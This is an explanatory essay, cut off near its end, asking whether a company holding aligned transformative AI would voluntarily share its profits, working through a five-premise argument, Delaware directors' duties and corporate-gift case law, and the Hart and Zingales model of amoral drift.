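# Would developers of aligned AI share the gains voluntarily? Shareholder duties, corporate promises and the evidence

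## What alignment leaves undecided, and the argument that firms will keep the gains

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to reliably do what its developer intends. A developer that solved it would control its system but would still have to decide whom the system should benefit.

Suppose a company has an AI that can do most of the work people are now paid to do, and that faithfully follows the company's instructions. The AI earns the company $1 trillion in profit a year, a little under 1% of the world's economic output. The company could divide this profit equally among the world's eight billion people, giving each about $125 a year, or pay it all to its owners, or spend it on more data centres. Alignment does not affect this choice, because the AI would carry out any of these plans equally well.

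Definitions of alignment differ on whose goals an AI should serve. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence* (2014), told the New York Times that alignment means making AI systems match "what the people building them are seeking to achieve". *AIs and alignment with human values*, a blog post that quotes him, identifies those people as private companies, above all OpenAI. An online essay, *The default outcome for aligned AGI still looks pretty bad*, separates the narrow problem of aligning an AI with its creator from the wider one of aligning it with humans as a whole, and predicts a grim outcome if only the narrow problem is solved. One reader replied that the two probably do not differ technically, because both require the same skill at interpreting what people want, and that which kind of alignment the world gets depends on the structures around the project.

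### The company, its owners and what they could share

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the economy and society is at least as large as that of the industrial revolution. Bostrom uses a looser test in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), which is artificial general intelligence (AGI) with the potential for profound effects across the economy, the labour market and national security. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) describe a more extreme case, where cheap machines can replace almost all human labour, including research, and economic growth speeds up by perhaps several orders of magnitude. They reason from this as an assumption and do not argue that it is likely.

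The imagined company has shareholders, the people and funds that each own part of it and have a claim on its profits. They elect a small board of directors to oversee the business. Because directors look after property that belongs largely to other people, the law places fiduciary duties on them. Cullen O'Keefe, a policy researcher with legal training, outlined these duties in *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O’Keefe* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview. The duty of loyalty requires directors to manage the company for its benefit, not for personal gain. The duty of care requires them to take adequate care that their decisions will benefit the company.

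A company like this could share two things, wealth and power. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes "democratisation of profits", which means spreading the money widely, from "democratisation of governance", which means bringing democratic processes into decisions about how AI is built and used. Power here means control over specific decisions. Bostrom lists those an AGI company could make for itself: which products to develop, whom to sell them to, at what price, and with what limits on their use.

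Company law already allows owners to separate control from profit. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, every share earns the same profit, but some shares carry one vote and others carry 1,000. If the imagined company sold a billion one-vote shares to the public and gave its founders a million 1,000-vote shares, the founders would receive about 0.1% of the profit, roughly $1 billion a year, and cast half the votes. A commenter on *The default outcome* expects a similar split on a much larger scale. Most people would live in material abundance on something like a basic income, at negligible cost to whoever controls the AI, but would have no say over how the universe's remaining resources are used.

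### How wealth reaches outsiders

Voluntary sharing means a transfer of wealth or power that no existing law requires the firm to make. A promise counts, even one that a court would later enforce, as long as the firm was free not to make it. Wealth can reach people outside the firm through five channels, but most of the wealth that reaches them is not shared voluntarily.

- Low prices. Customers gain when they pay less for the AI than it is worth to them. Where several companies sell similar systems, Bostrom expects competition to eat up a substantial part of the profit they could otherwise earn. No law forces those price cuts, but rivals do, so this is voluntary sharing only when a company charges less than it could get.
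- Wages. The labour market mostly sets these, and only pay above the market rate is voluntary. The channel may also narrow as profits grow. Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist and Nobel laureate, argues that technology companies cannot earn back what they are spending on AI unless it replaces human workers, as Ma reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech giants can’t profit from their astronomical investments* (2025).
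- Taxes. These are compulsory. They pay for services in the company's home country and in the countries where its shareholders declare their dividends and capital gains.
- Share ownership. Anyone who can afford shares can buy a part of the profits, but that is a purchase. It becomes voluntary sharing when the company or its founders give shares away. Ownership is very uneven at present: Bostrom puts the richest 1% of Americans at 54% of the country's publicly traded stock.
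- Gifts. Donations, free services and pledges of future profit are voluntary.

A company that never gave anything away could still enrich many people through taxes and cheap products. The argument that firms will keep the gains concerns the gains that law and competition don't force them to share.

### The standard that keeping the gains would fail

Companies ordinarily keep their lawful profits, so calling this a failure requires a standard. Bostrom proposed one in *Superintelligence*, the common good principle. As quoted in *Superintelligence 28*, part of a reading guide to the book, the principle is that people should develop superintelligence only "for the benefit of all of humanity" and in keeping with "widely shared ethical ideals". Bostrom thought it useful to promote such a principle early, while nobody yet knows who stands to gain most.

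*(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* argues for universal benefit on the grounds that a developer of superintelligence exposes everyone to the risk of catastrophe, and people who bear a risk they didn't choose have a fair claim to part of the reward. O'Keefe adds that an extra dollar does less for a rich person's happiness than for a poor person's. He was the lead author of the windfall clause, a binding promise to give away extreme profits, which has the principle of universal benefit as its moral basis. The summary in *FHI Report*, from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, argues that a transformative AI programmed mainly to serve its developer's shareholders could make that arrangement permanent, and that much of humanity's potential would then be lost even if nobody died.

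Some company leaders have endorsed the same aim. Seger and colleagues quote Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, who said it would be a failure if most of AI's value went to a handful of companies on the American West Coast. They also quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who wants the benefits to reach as many people as possible. The imagined company violates the principle if it pays its taxes but charges what the market will bear and keeps everything else. The principle is less clear about power. It requires that all of humanity benefit, which a company could arguably achieve by sharing only money while its founders kept every vote.

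### The argument in five premises

The case for expecting failure has five premises.

1. The company that develops transformative AI captures gains large enough to matter to everyone else.
2. Its directors must maximise the company's value to its shareholders.
3. Sharing the gains lowers that value.
4. The directors do what premise 2 demands of them, because the law compels them or because other pressures do.
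5. None of this changes when the gains become extreme.

Therefore the company will not share the gains voluntarily.

Few writers set out all five premises together. *The default outcome* comes closest. It argues that for-profit companies do much of the leading work on AI, that companies that maximise profit often act against the public interest, and that an AI that serves its maker would therefore concentrate power in very few hands. Other writers assert one or two premises at a time.

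*All Watched Over* (2026) observes that AI improves by using more computing power, data and electricity, so the best systems keep getting bigger and more expensive. The few parties able to afford them might capture all the economic value they generate. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has described AGI as a "country of geniuses" in a data centre, and *All Watched Over* asks who rules that country. The *FHI Report* is more guarded and rates such profits as unlikely but not implausible. O'Keefe sets the threshold for a windfall at 1% of gross world product, which the imagined company almost reaches. He thinks gains could be concentrated even if most people keep their jobs, because the shareholders are few and live in few countries.

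Hinton has stated the second premise more bluntly than most. In 2023, shortly after leaving Google, he said the company was behaving as responsibly as anyone could expect under capitalism, but that it was "legally obliged to maximize utility for its shareholders", which is different from serving all people (Royle, 2023, *‘Godfather of A.I.’ says Elon Musk and the White House have asked*). He made the same claim about large AI companies in a later podcast, saying that they must try to maximise profits for shareholders but have no comparable duty not to wipe out human beings (CEOInterviews, *Geoffrey Hinton on corporate responsibility*). O'Keefe's version is milder. He describes companies as primarily vehicles for generating returns to investors, and does not blame greed.

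The third premise is partly arithmetic. If investors value the imagined company at twenty times its yearly profit, a permanent promise to give away a tenth of that profit takes $2 trillion off the value of its shares. A commenter on the *FHI Report* who posts as Larks showed how a large pledge could also deter new investment, using the example of a moderately risky project that returns 20% before tax. Corporate tax at about 25% removes 5 points, and a pledge of half the profit removes another 10 if the donation is not tax-deductible. The remaining 5% is almost certainly less than the cost of raising the money, so the company drops the project. Larks also doubted that clever financing could help much, because a company is worth the cash its owners expect to receive and the pledge reduces that cash by a set amount. The premise applies to giving on this scale, not to modest donations that pay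 for themselves in goodwill, which are closer to advertising.

Premise 4 offers two explanations for why directors would comply, legal duty and pressure. Hinton's remarks about legal duty belong to the first. He describes the second in *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, where he calls Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI over safety concerns, "caught in a bind" because having to raise money to compete makes it very hard to keep the public good as its main goal. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the *Harvard Law Review*, also relies on pressure. It predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic, despite their unusual structures, will undergo amoral drift, the tendency of companies to shed social commitments under market pressure. Both companies limited what ordinary shareholders could do but remained exposed to "superstakeholders", other parties who hold large stakes in the company's future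 profits and push for profit just as hard.

The last premise is there to block an escape. Someone could grant everything so far about today's companies and still expect a change of heart at $1 trillion a year, when the owners already have more than they could spend. *Aligned AI is dual use technology* rejects that hope. People with money will always find more to consume, on this view, and at the limit they can spend it on extending their own lives. A commenter there added that AI companies are already free to pledge all their profits to the public and mostly do not, so it would be strange to expect far more altruism once the sums become astronomical. (Another commenter named OpenAI, which at the time capped its investors' returns, as an exception.)

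### "May not" and "will not"

Premise 4 rests on law or on pressure, so the argument has two forms. In the legal form, the company is not allowed to share the gains, because directors who gave away $500 billion would breach their duty and a shareholder could take them to court. In the motivational form, the company will not share them even if the law allows it, because the people in charge do not want to or cannot afford to.

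O'Keefe's colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute had liked the idea of a windfall clause for some time but had not pursued it, partly because they worried that fiduciary duty ruled it out. O'Keefe studied the law and concluded that an American company may make such a promise, since courts give directors wide discretion to judge what serves the company. He said it was "a separate question" whether the promise was in the company's economic interest.

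Suppose he is right, and the imagined company's lawyer tells the board that it may give away $100 billion this year. The directors still vote against it, because their competitors are spending similar sums on data centres, their senior staff hold shares, and their investors could replace them at the next election. If "must" in premise 2 refers to these incentives instead of a legal duty, the other premises are unchanged and the conclusion still stands, so rebutting the legal reading would show only that the directors had a choice.

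O'Keefe says that many people working in AI want to do the right thing but feel held back by both economics and fiduciary duty. A clear legal answer would remove the second constraint, but it would make no difference to directors who never wanted to give.

The two readings also need different evidence. Statutes and court decisions can settle the legal one, at least for companies in a given jurisdiction. The motivational one is a forecast of what companies will do, and it comes in degrees, since a company might give away nothing, 1%, or a third. One commenter on *Aligned AI is dual use technology* disputed this forecast, arguing that no AI company has enough "evil" in it to hand everything to its shareholders, because the engineers and the whole board would have to agree and a single whistleblower could bring in the government. A ruling on directors' duties could not show whether the commenter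 is right about engineers and boards.

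## What the law requires of directors in an ordinary company

Premise 2 of the argument is that directors must maximise the company's value to its shareholders. In Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, this is close to the legal duty but misleading about what courts enforce. A board that can explain how the company will gain from giving money away faces little legal risk unless the gift is very large, but it takes a real risk if it openly puts the public ahead of shareholders.

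The law of the state where a company is incorporated governs relations among its directors, managers and shareholders, even if the company does all its business elsewhere. Open Casebook's *The Delaware General Corporation Law* notes that the US Supreme Court treated this rule as well settled in 1982. Employment and environmental law still come from the places where the company operates. The directors of an AI company with offices in California and data centres in Texas may therefore owe their duties under Delaware law.

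### How courts state the duty

The case most people cite is *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company*, which the Michigan Supreme Court decided in 1919. By 1916 the company had a surplus of about $112 million, and Henry Ford, who owned 58% of the shares, announced an end to special dividends. He planned to build a huge new plant and cut the price of a car from $440 to $360, and he said he wanted to spread the benefits of the industrial system to as many people as possible. The Dodge brothers, who owned 10% and were by then making their own cars, sued. The court wrote that a business corporation exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders, and it ordered the company to pay a dividend of about $19 million. It also lifted a lower court's ban on the new plant, reasoning that judges are not business experts, and made no order about prices.

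So Ford lost on the dividend but kept the two policies that would do most for workers and customers. The ruling also doesn't bind Delaware courts. Berger, a corporate lawyer who regards shareholder primacy as a fairly recent idea, cites former Delaware chancellor William Allen's recollection that the case got "scant attention" in the 1960s.

Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes, decided a case involving a similar owner in 2010. The classified advertising site craigslist charged only for job postings in certain cities and apartment listings in New York. In *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, Chancellor Chandler (2010) found that the company made little effort to maximise profits. One of its three shareholders, Phillip Knowlton, began demanding in 2002 that it charge for more. The other two, Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster, resisted, and in 2004 Knowlton sold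 his 28.4% stake to eBay.

When eBay launched a rival site, Newmark and Buckmaster used their control of craigslist's board against eBay. They adopted a rights plan, or poison pill, that stopped eBay from buying more craigslist shares and made its existing shares hard to sell. They staggered the election of directors so that eBay could no longer elect a director on its own. They also offered new shares on terms that eBay declined, and its stake fell to 24.9% as a result. Chandler cancelled the rights plan and the share offer but let the staggered board stand.

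The two men had defended the rights plan as a way to protect craigslist's culture of community service. Chandler answered that directors who choose the for-profit form must act "to promote the value of the corporation for the benefit of its stockholders". *The Corporate Objective after eBay v. Newmark* (2017) opens with this passage, which many commentators took as proof that a company may pursue no other goal.

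The order still left craigslist free to keep giving away its listings, because eBay had challenged the defensive measures and not the prices. Brady (2010), in *Court of Chancery Rescinds craigslist's Poison Pill and Right of First Refusal*, notes that the court called the case unique. The law firm Morris James, in *eBay Domestic Holdings Inc. v. Newmark* (2010), concludes that people who want to run a company as a hobby should not take investors' money.

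In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Vice Chancellor Laster (2024) stated the duty more exactly, saying that directors must seek to maximise the corporation's long-term value for the benefit of its stockholders. The words "seek" and "long-term" give directors discretion, because a board can be wrong about what will be profitable, and the profits can be decades away.

### Why courts rarely enforce it

Laster separates the standard of conduct, which describes what directors ought to do, from the standard of review, the test a court applies when somebody sues. The usual test is the business judgment rule. If the directors informed themselves and had no personal stake in the decision, the court presumes that they acted in good faith for the company and does not ask whether they chose well. A shareholder who sues has to overcome that presumption.

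*Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968) shows how far a court may go to avoid second-guessing a board. Philip Wrigley owned about 80% of the Chicago Cubs and refused to install lights at the team's stadium, although every other major league baseball team played night games. William Shlensky, a minority shareholder, blamed this for the team's financial losses. He alleged that Wrigley refused because he believed baseball was a daytime sport and worried that night games would harm the neighbourhood. The Illinois appellate court dismissed the suit because Shlensky had not alleged fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest. It also suggested a business reason for the refusal, which was that a decline in the neighbourhood might eventually reduce attendance and the stadium's value. That reasoning protects directors who may have had public motives, but the court did not say that they could disregard the shareholders.

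Delaware cases leave directors similar discretion. In *Nemec v. Shrader*, a company bought out its retired executives at about $162 a share, as their contracts allowed, just before it sold a business unit for roughly $700 a share. The buyout left about $60 million more for the remaining shareholders. The Delaware Supreme Court found no breach of duty. In Laster's view, the board could equally have let the retirees keep the $60 million if it believed that seeing retirees treated well would make staff work harder and stay longer.

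Lipshaw (2021) concludes that statements about maximising shareholder wealth are better described as meaningless than as right or wrong, because the business judgment rule protects almost any division of a company's surplus if directors can state how it relates to the company's interests. This seems too strong, since Newmark and Buckmaster lost partly because Chandler took such a statement seriously.

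Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporation statute also lets a company's charter, its founding document, exempt directors from personal liability for damages if they breach the duty of care. The legislature passed it in 1986, the year after the state's Supreme Court held directors liable for approving the sale of a company too hastily. Such clauses are now common, but they do not cover disloyalty, bad faith, knowing violations of law or improper personal gain, and they do not stop a court from blocking a decision before the company carries it out.

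In *McRitchie*, Meta's directors pleaded their exculpation clause. Laster dismissed the suit on other grounds but rejected that defence, reasoning that directors who deliberately pursue the wrong objective have conceivably acted in bad faith, which the clause does not excuse. The clause therefore gives a careless director more protection than a careful, honest one who works for somebody other than the shareholders.

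### Corporate gifts

Giving money away is harder to justify than a bad investment, since the company doesn't expect to be repaid. In the past, courts often held that companies had no power to make gifts unless they got something in return. Section 122(9) of the Delaware statute now gives every corporation the power to donate for the public welfare and for charitable, scientific or educational purposes. It sets no maximum, but directors must still use the power in line with their duties.

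The leading case from outside Delaware is *A.P. Smith Manufacturing Co. v. Barlow* (1953). A.P. Smith, a New Jersey maker of valves and fire hydrants, voted in 1951 to give $1,500 to Princeton University, and some shareholders objected. The New Jersey Supreme Court upheld the gift, reasoning that companies depend on a healthy society and an educated population. It noted that the amount was modest and that the directors were not indulging a pet charity.

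Delaware's Court of Chancery considered a bigger gift in *Theodora Holding Corp. v. Henderson* (1969). Girard Henderson controlled Alexander Dawson, a company that gave stock worth about $528,000 to a foundation to pay for a camp for underprivileged boys. A company formed by his former wife challenged the gift. That company held 11,000 of Alexander Dawson's 40,500 shares, according to Vice Chancellor Marvel's opinion. Alexander Dawson's income that year was $19.1 million, according to Quimbee's account of the case, so the gift was about 2.8% of it.

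The court upheld the gift and set the test that lawyers still use. According to LexPlug's *Theodora Holding Corporation v. Henderson*, the recipient must be a legitimate charity and the amount must be reasonable, with the limits on tax deductions as a guide. The court added that such gifts help to justify large private holdings and so benefit the shareholders in the long run. Lawyers for a very profitable AI company would surely cite that reasoning to defend a large gift.

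In *Kahn v. Sullivan* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld a settlement that let the oil company Occidental Petroleum spend more than $50 million on a museum for the art collection of its chairman, Armand Hammer. A committee of outside directors had approved the project, and shareholders had sued. The trial judge remarked that as a shareholder he might vote for new directors, and that as a committee member he might have voted against the museum. But he was deciding whether the settlement was fair given how weak the claims looked under the business judgment rule, so the case is not a full ruling on the gift itself.

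Directors are still bound by the doctrine of waste. A company wastes its assets when it exchanges them for so little that no sensible business person could think the exchange fair, or when it gives them away for no corporate purpose. Plaintiffs very rarely prove waste. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) relies on a summary of the law that allows the benefit to the company to be intangible, noneconomic or uncertain. The paper considers a promise made long before any windfall, when its expected cost is small. A board that gives away profit the company already holds cannot use that small expected cost as a defence.

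### Strine against Stout and Elhauge

Leo Strine was chief justice of Delaware when he published *The Dangers of Denial* (2015), which Laster quotes at length. He argued that, within the limits of their discretion, directors must treat stockholder welfare as their only end and may consider other interests only as a means to it. He pointed to the structure of the law, which gives enforceable rights only to stockholders. He objected to scholars denying this because people who believe that directors are already free to serve everyone will put less effort into environmental, labour and consumer regulation, which he thought more effective.

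Lynn Stout, a law professor at Cornell, held that Strine's "must" was a myth. In *Why We Should Stop Teaching Dodge v. Ford* (2008), she argued that the famous sentence about profit was an aside in a dispute over a majority owner's treatment of minority shareholders, and that modern courts rarely use it to overrule a board. Einer Elhauge of Harvard went further in *Sacrificing Corporate Profits in the Public Interest* (2005), arguing that directors have a legal right to give up some profit for the public good. He argued that the donation statutes do not require a payoff, and that courts that imagine one, as in *Shlensky*, are in effect allowing the sacrifice. He also thought directors should have this freedom, because shareholders of a large company are far from the people it affects and feel little social or moral pressure about its conduct, while managers feel that pressure and should be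 able to respond. But he did not think it would allow a board to give away most of the company.

The American Law Institute, a group of lawyers and judges that publishes influential restatements of the law, took a similar position to Elhauge's. Its principles of corporate governance let a company devote a reasonable amount to humanitarian and philanthropic purposes even if this does not increase profit. Lyman Johnson and David Millon, whom Strine quotes in *Corporate Power is Corporate Purpose II*, read Delaware law as giving founders broad freedom to choose a company's purpose. Strine replied that he "passionately" agreed with them about what the law should be but disagreed about what it is.

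For most decisions the two camps predict the same result. A board that cuts prices, funds a university or spends heavily on safety will win in court, either because the law lets directors sacrifice profit or because courts accept even a weak argument that the decision serves long-term profit. The camps disagree about a board that openly denies having that long-term aim. Strine has the stronger case on that question, at least in Delaware, because *eBay* and *McRitchie* both came after Elhauge's article and both describe the duty as Strine does. Stout and Elhauge have a stronger case about outcomes, since no well-known Delaware decision has made disinterested directors pay damages for giving too much to charity.

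Geoffrey Hinton's claim that Google was legally obliged to serve its shareholders therefore fairly describes the directors' aim. But it does not follow that a court would punish them for spending more on safety or charging less for a product.

### Value to shareholders of this company only

Some reformers have tried to make directors' duty to shareholders protect the public too. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, sued the company's directors, including its founder Mark Zuckerberg. He argued that sensible investors spread their money across the whole market and do well when the economy does well, so Meta's directors breach their duty when they raise its profit by harming everyone else. Institutional investors held 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares. McRitchie cited reports that the company had put user engagement ahead of teenagers' mental health. He also contrasted the $5 billion on safety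 that Meta had cited in its own defence with the $44 billion it spent on buying back its shares in 2021.

Laster assumed that the allegations were true and still dismissed the case. He held that directors owe their duty to stockholders as investors in that one company, not in other roles, such as employee, customer or owner of other shares. He acknowledged that companies can profit by pushing costs onto others, as a polluting factory does, but thought corporate law was the wrong way to address this. In his view, a small state that tried to regulate the world's companies through directors' duties would lose them to other states. He also warned that under McRitchie's model, competing firms that all served the same diversified owners might restrict output and raise prices together, enriching the owners at customers' expense.

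An AI company could take a lot of business from other firms that its shareholders also own. On Laster's reasoning, its directors may ignore those losses. It seems to follow that they would have to justify a gift by its benefit to the company, rather than by saying that it makes shareholders richer elsewhere or that most shareholders are generous and would approve.

Delaware directors may not knowingly break the law for profit, even if the gain exceeds the fine. So if a legislature taxes or regulates the gains from AI, directors cannot use their loyalty to shareholders to justify disobeying.

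### Giving away 1%, 10% and half of $1 trillion

Suppose the imagined company with a profit of $1 trillion a year is an ordinary Delaware corporation with many shareholders, no controlling owner and an exculpation clause. Its board wants to give money to an independent charity for the world's poorest people, and no director has any tie to the charity.

Only shareholders could sue, whether the board gave too much or nothing at all. They would normally bring a derivative suit, which is a claim on the company's behalf, and any damages would go to the company. They would first have to ask the board to sue or show that the directors could not judge such a request impartially. Employees, customers and the charity's intended beneficiaries would have no claim.

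A gift of 1% of income would be $10 billion. It would be far larger than the gifts in the decided cases, but a smaller share of income than Henderson's gift, which would be equivalent to about $28 billion here. The business judgment rule would apply, and a suit challenging the gift would almost certainly fail at the start.

A gift of 10%, or $100 billion, would reach the limit of what the tax code lets a company deduct, which the *Theodora* court used as a guide. American companies can deduct gifts of up to 10% of their taxable income, though since 2026 only the part above 1% is deductible. The business judgment rule would still apply and the directors would probably win in court, but they would want a written record of what the company expects in return, perhaps easier recruitment or public goodwill.

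Half the profit is $500 billion, and no precedent involves a gift of nearly that size. A shareholder would allege waste and bad faith, and the result would depend heavily on the board's reasons. Suppose Congress is about to impose an extra 80% tax on AI profits, and the directors conclude after serious study that a $500 billion gift would prevent it. The gift would then be cheaper than the tax, and a court might well accept it as a business decision. If the board instead writes in its minutes that humanity has a better claim to the money than the shareholders do, it has admitted to pursuing the wrong objective. The exculpation clause would not help. The directors could never repay $500 billion, so the important remedy is an order stopping the payment, and a judge would have good grounds to issue one.

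The board could transfer the same $500 billion with much less legal risk by charging customers less than by giving the money away. Low prices look like a way to win customers, and even Henry Ford, who had said publicly that he wanted to benefit other people, kept his lower prices.

An informed and uncoerced vote by shareholders with no personal interest in the gift would make the two smaller gifts practically immune from challenge. *Did Delaware Really Kill Corporate Law* (Gatti 2020) explains that even in mergers, Delaware courts replace their closer scrutiny with the business judgment rule after such a vote. A claim that the $500 billion gift was waste would survive in theory, because traditionally only a unanimous vote can excuse waste. In practice, a judge would hesitate to call a gift irrational after most of the disinterested shareholders had agreed to it.

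A founder who controls the votes can keep a generous board in office, but the other shareholders can still sue, as eBay did. They would also bear most of the cost. Zuckerberg had majority control of Meta with 13.6% of its equity. A founder with that stake would in effect contribute $68 billion of the $500 billion, and the other owners would contribute $432 billion. If the money went to the founder's own foundation, a court could require proof that the deal was entirely fair to the company. Delaware softened this rule in March 2025. Approval by a committee of disinterested directors or by a vote of disinterested shareholders now protects most transactions that benefit a controlling shareholder.

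**Permission in the charter** makes the most difference for the largest gift. Laster described how a Delaware charter could limit a company's purpose, restrict its directors' powers, or redirect their duties towards a wider group of investors. By the same logic, a charter could require the company to give half of its profits above some level to a charity, and directors who made those payments would be doing their job. (A separate statute gives public benefit corporations a version of this.) Laster's remarks were not necessary to his decision and he phrased some of them cautiously, so the point is not settled. Investors who buy into a company with such a charter know what they are getting, but adding such terms later requires a board recommendation and stockholder approval, as *The Delaware Way* explains.

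The case law thus supports a board that shares a tenth of an enormous profit. To share half, the board would need evidence that doing so benefits the company, or the shareholders' consent. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) summarizes the general position well: the business judgment rule protects directors' discretion, but that discretion depends on shareholders' acquiescence.

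### When the company is for sale

Directors have much less freedom once they decide to sell the company for cash, as in *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986). Hamermesh and Strine (2017) note that the broad discretion Delaware gave directors applied when there was no conflict of interest and no fundamental transaction such as a merger.

Revlon, a cosmetics company, was trying to escape a takeover by Pantry Pride. To defend itself, it had bought back 10 million shares, largely in exchange for debt notes, whose market price then fell. Pantry Pride raised its offer to $56.25 a share and announced that it would beat any rival bid. Revlon's board nevertheless agreed to sell the company to an investment firm, Forstmann Little, for $57.25 a share, on terms that effectively ended the bidding. In return, Forstmann agreed, among other things, to support the value of the notes.

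The Delaware Supreme Court found that Revlon's directors had breached their duty of loyalty. It wrote that a board may look after other groups if there are "rationally related benefits accruing to the stockholders", but in an auction the company is about to lose its independence, so stockholders can't gain any long-term benefit. The directors had become auctioneers with a duty to get the best price. It made no difference that many of the noteholders were probably also Revlon shareholders.

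Suppose the imagined AI company is for sale, and one bidder offers $10 trillion in cash while another offers $9 trillion and promises to give half of all future profits to the public. The board would have to prefer the first bid, even if every director thought the second was better for the world. It could avoid the choice by declining to sell. The *Revlon* duty applies when a board sells control of the company or breaks it up, and a merger paid for in shares of another widely held company does not usually trigger it. An informed vote of disinterested shareholders can also restore the business judgment rule afterwards, though shareholders might be hard to persuade to accept the lower bid.

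### Britain, Nevada and Texas

British law also gives priority to shareholders, but in softer words. Under section 172 of the Companies Act 2006, a director must act in the way he or she considers, in good faith, most likely to promote the company's success for the benefit of its members, meaning its shareholders. In doing so the director must have regard to employees, suppliers, customers, the community and the environment, which Delaware law does not require. Those groups cannot sue if the director fails to do this. The section does not generally allow directors to put those groups' interests ahead of shareholders', but it makes an exception for a company whose stated purposes go beyond benefiting its members.

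Nevada law departs further from premise 2. Its statute lets directors consider employees, customers, the community and society, and does not require them to treat any one group's interests as the dominant factor. To win damages, a plaintiff must generally prove intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law. In 2025 Nevada also narrowed the duties of controlling shareholders.

In the same year, Texas wrote the business judgment rule into its statute for listed companies. It also let those companies set a minimum shareholding, as high as 3% of the shares, that a shareholder or group must own before suing on the company's behalf. The imagined company would be worth $20 trillion if valued at twenty times its yearly profit. If it set the minimum at 3%, shareholders would need $600 billion of shares to bring such a suit over even the largest gift.

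The Delaware amendments of 2025 dealt with conflicts of interest and access to company records. They did not change the object of the directors' duty, as *McRitchie* describes it. But a company can leave Delaware if its board proposes the move and its shareholders approve. In February 2025, in a case about the travel company TripAdvisor's plan to move to Nevada, the Delaware Supreme Court held that the business judgment rule protects such a decision when the company has no particular lawsuit or deal in view. A founder with a majority of the votes who wanted to give away half the profits could start by reincorporating the company in another state.

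## Pressures that favour profit even where the law allows giving

Delaware law would probably let the imagined company give away a tenth of its $1 trillion profit. The motivational reading of premise 4 is that the directors would still refuse, because investors, staff, suppliers and rivals all push them towards profit. The evidence for this is fairly good when a company still needs other people's money and skills, but weaker when it already earns a windfall.

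### How shareholders who care about harm still sell to a bidder who doesn't

*Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) coined the term "amoral drift" and modelled how companies shed their social commitments. The model assumes that many investors dislike harming others but feel bound to prevent harm only when they are responsible for it. Such an investor will pay full price for shares in a tobacco or gun company, yet might vote against a harmful plan if asked.

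Suppose a company can run its business cleanly and be worth $100 a share, or run it dirtily and be worth $150 a share while doing $60 of harm per share to outsiders. Anna, a small shareholder, counts each dollar of harm she is responsible for as a loss of 90 cents to herself. If the company holds a vote, she assumes hers will decide it, since her vote matters only in that case. The dirty plan is then worth $150 minus $54, or $96 a share, to her, so she votes for the clean one at $100. Any shareholder who counts a dollar of harm as a loss of more than five-sixths of a dollar would do the same.

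Now a bidder who cares only about money offers $120 for every share, whether or not he ends up with a majority. He says that if he gets a majority, he will run the company dirtily and force out the remaining owners at $110. Anna faces three possibilities.

- Enough other people sell to him anyway. She gets $120 if she sells and $110 if she refuses.
- Too few people sell, whatever she does. She can sell at $120 and buy her share back at $100.
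- Her decision settles the matter. Selling brings her $20 more than the clean company is worth, but it makes her responsible for harm that she counts as $54, so she is $34 worse off.

Selling gains her at least $10 in the first two cases and loses her $34 in the third, so she should sell unless her chance of being decisive is above about 23%. In a company with a million small shareholders that chance is tiny, and the harm lowers the value of selling to her by only a fraction of a cent. Everyone else reasons the same way, so the bid succeeds even if every shareholder would have voted against it, and the bidder makes $30 a share. Directors who expect this have a reason to adopt the dirty plan themselves before a bidder does.

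Nobody bids for a dirty company in order to clean it up, because the investor would have to pay $150 for shares that would then be worth $100. Everyone who favoured the change would prefer somebody else to pay for it.

Anna's behaviour depends on how she thinks about responsibility. If she asked what would happen if everybody sold, as a follower of Kant might, she would refuse the offer. Hart and Zingales say the unrestricted takeover market no longer exists in the United States, because Delaware law now makes it hard for a bidder to pay the remaining owners much less than the first sellers. Poison pills like the one craigslist adopted also force a bidder to win a vote first, and Anna would vote for the clean company.

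In the model, every shareholder votes for profit over a plain gift. If the company gives away $50 a share and this does $50 of good, Anna could instead take the $50 as profit and donate it herself. She would vote for the company's gift only if she valued a stranger's dollar more than her own, and the model assumes no shareholder does. In this case, Hart and Zingales accept the economist Milton Friedman's view that charity is a job for individuals. They also mention Morgan and Tumlinson (2012), who found that a company can sometimes fund a public good that each owner would have left to the others. A gift to all of humanity might be an example.

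A donation can't reverse some decisions, such as who may use a powerful AI and for what. Amoral drift applies more directly to these decisions than to how money is divided.

### Directors and fund managers who misread their duty

With takeovers weakened, Hart and Zingales think drift survives mainly because directors and fund managers believe they must maximise shareholder value. Their example is Martin Shkreli, who ran the drug company Turing and raised the price of Daraprim fifty-fold. He said Delaware law required him to do everything he could to maximise his shareholders' return. They answer that he could safely have justified leaving the price alone by saying that the increase would ruin the company's reputation, as it did.

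Hart and Zingales also call the general belief mistaken, but that view is hard to maintain after *McRitchie*. Shkreli was wrong to think that this aim required a particular price.

Fund managers now cast most shareholder votes. Households owned 80% of publicly traded American shares in 1970, when Friedman wrote on the subject, and 27% by the time of Hart and Zingales's article. US pension law requires a fund's managers to act solely in its members' interest, which managers generally take to mean financial interest. They may therefore support a profitable plan that most members would reject.

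This pressure is probably weak at the imagined company, which can afford good lawyers. It could matter more at a small company whose directors rely on a vague idea of the law.

### The need to raise money

OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by donations. Elon Musk gave it $38 million, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). The founders, including Musk, later decided they needed a for-profit entity to attract the best staff and raise large sums.

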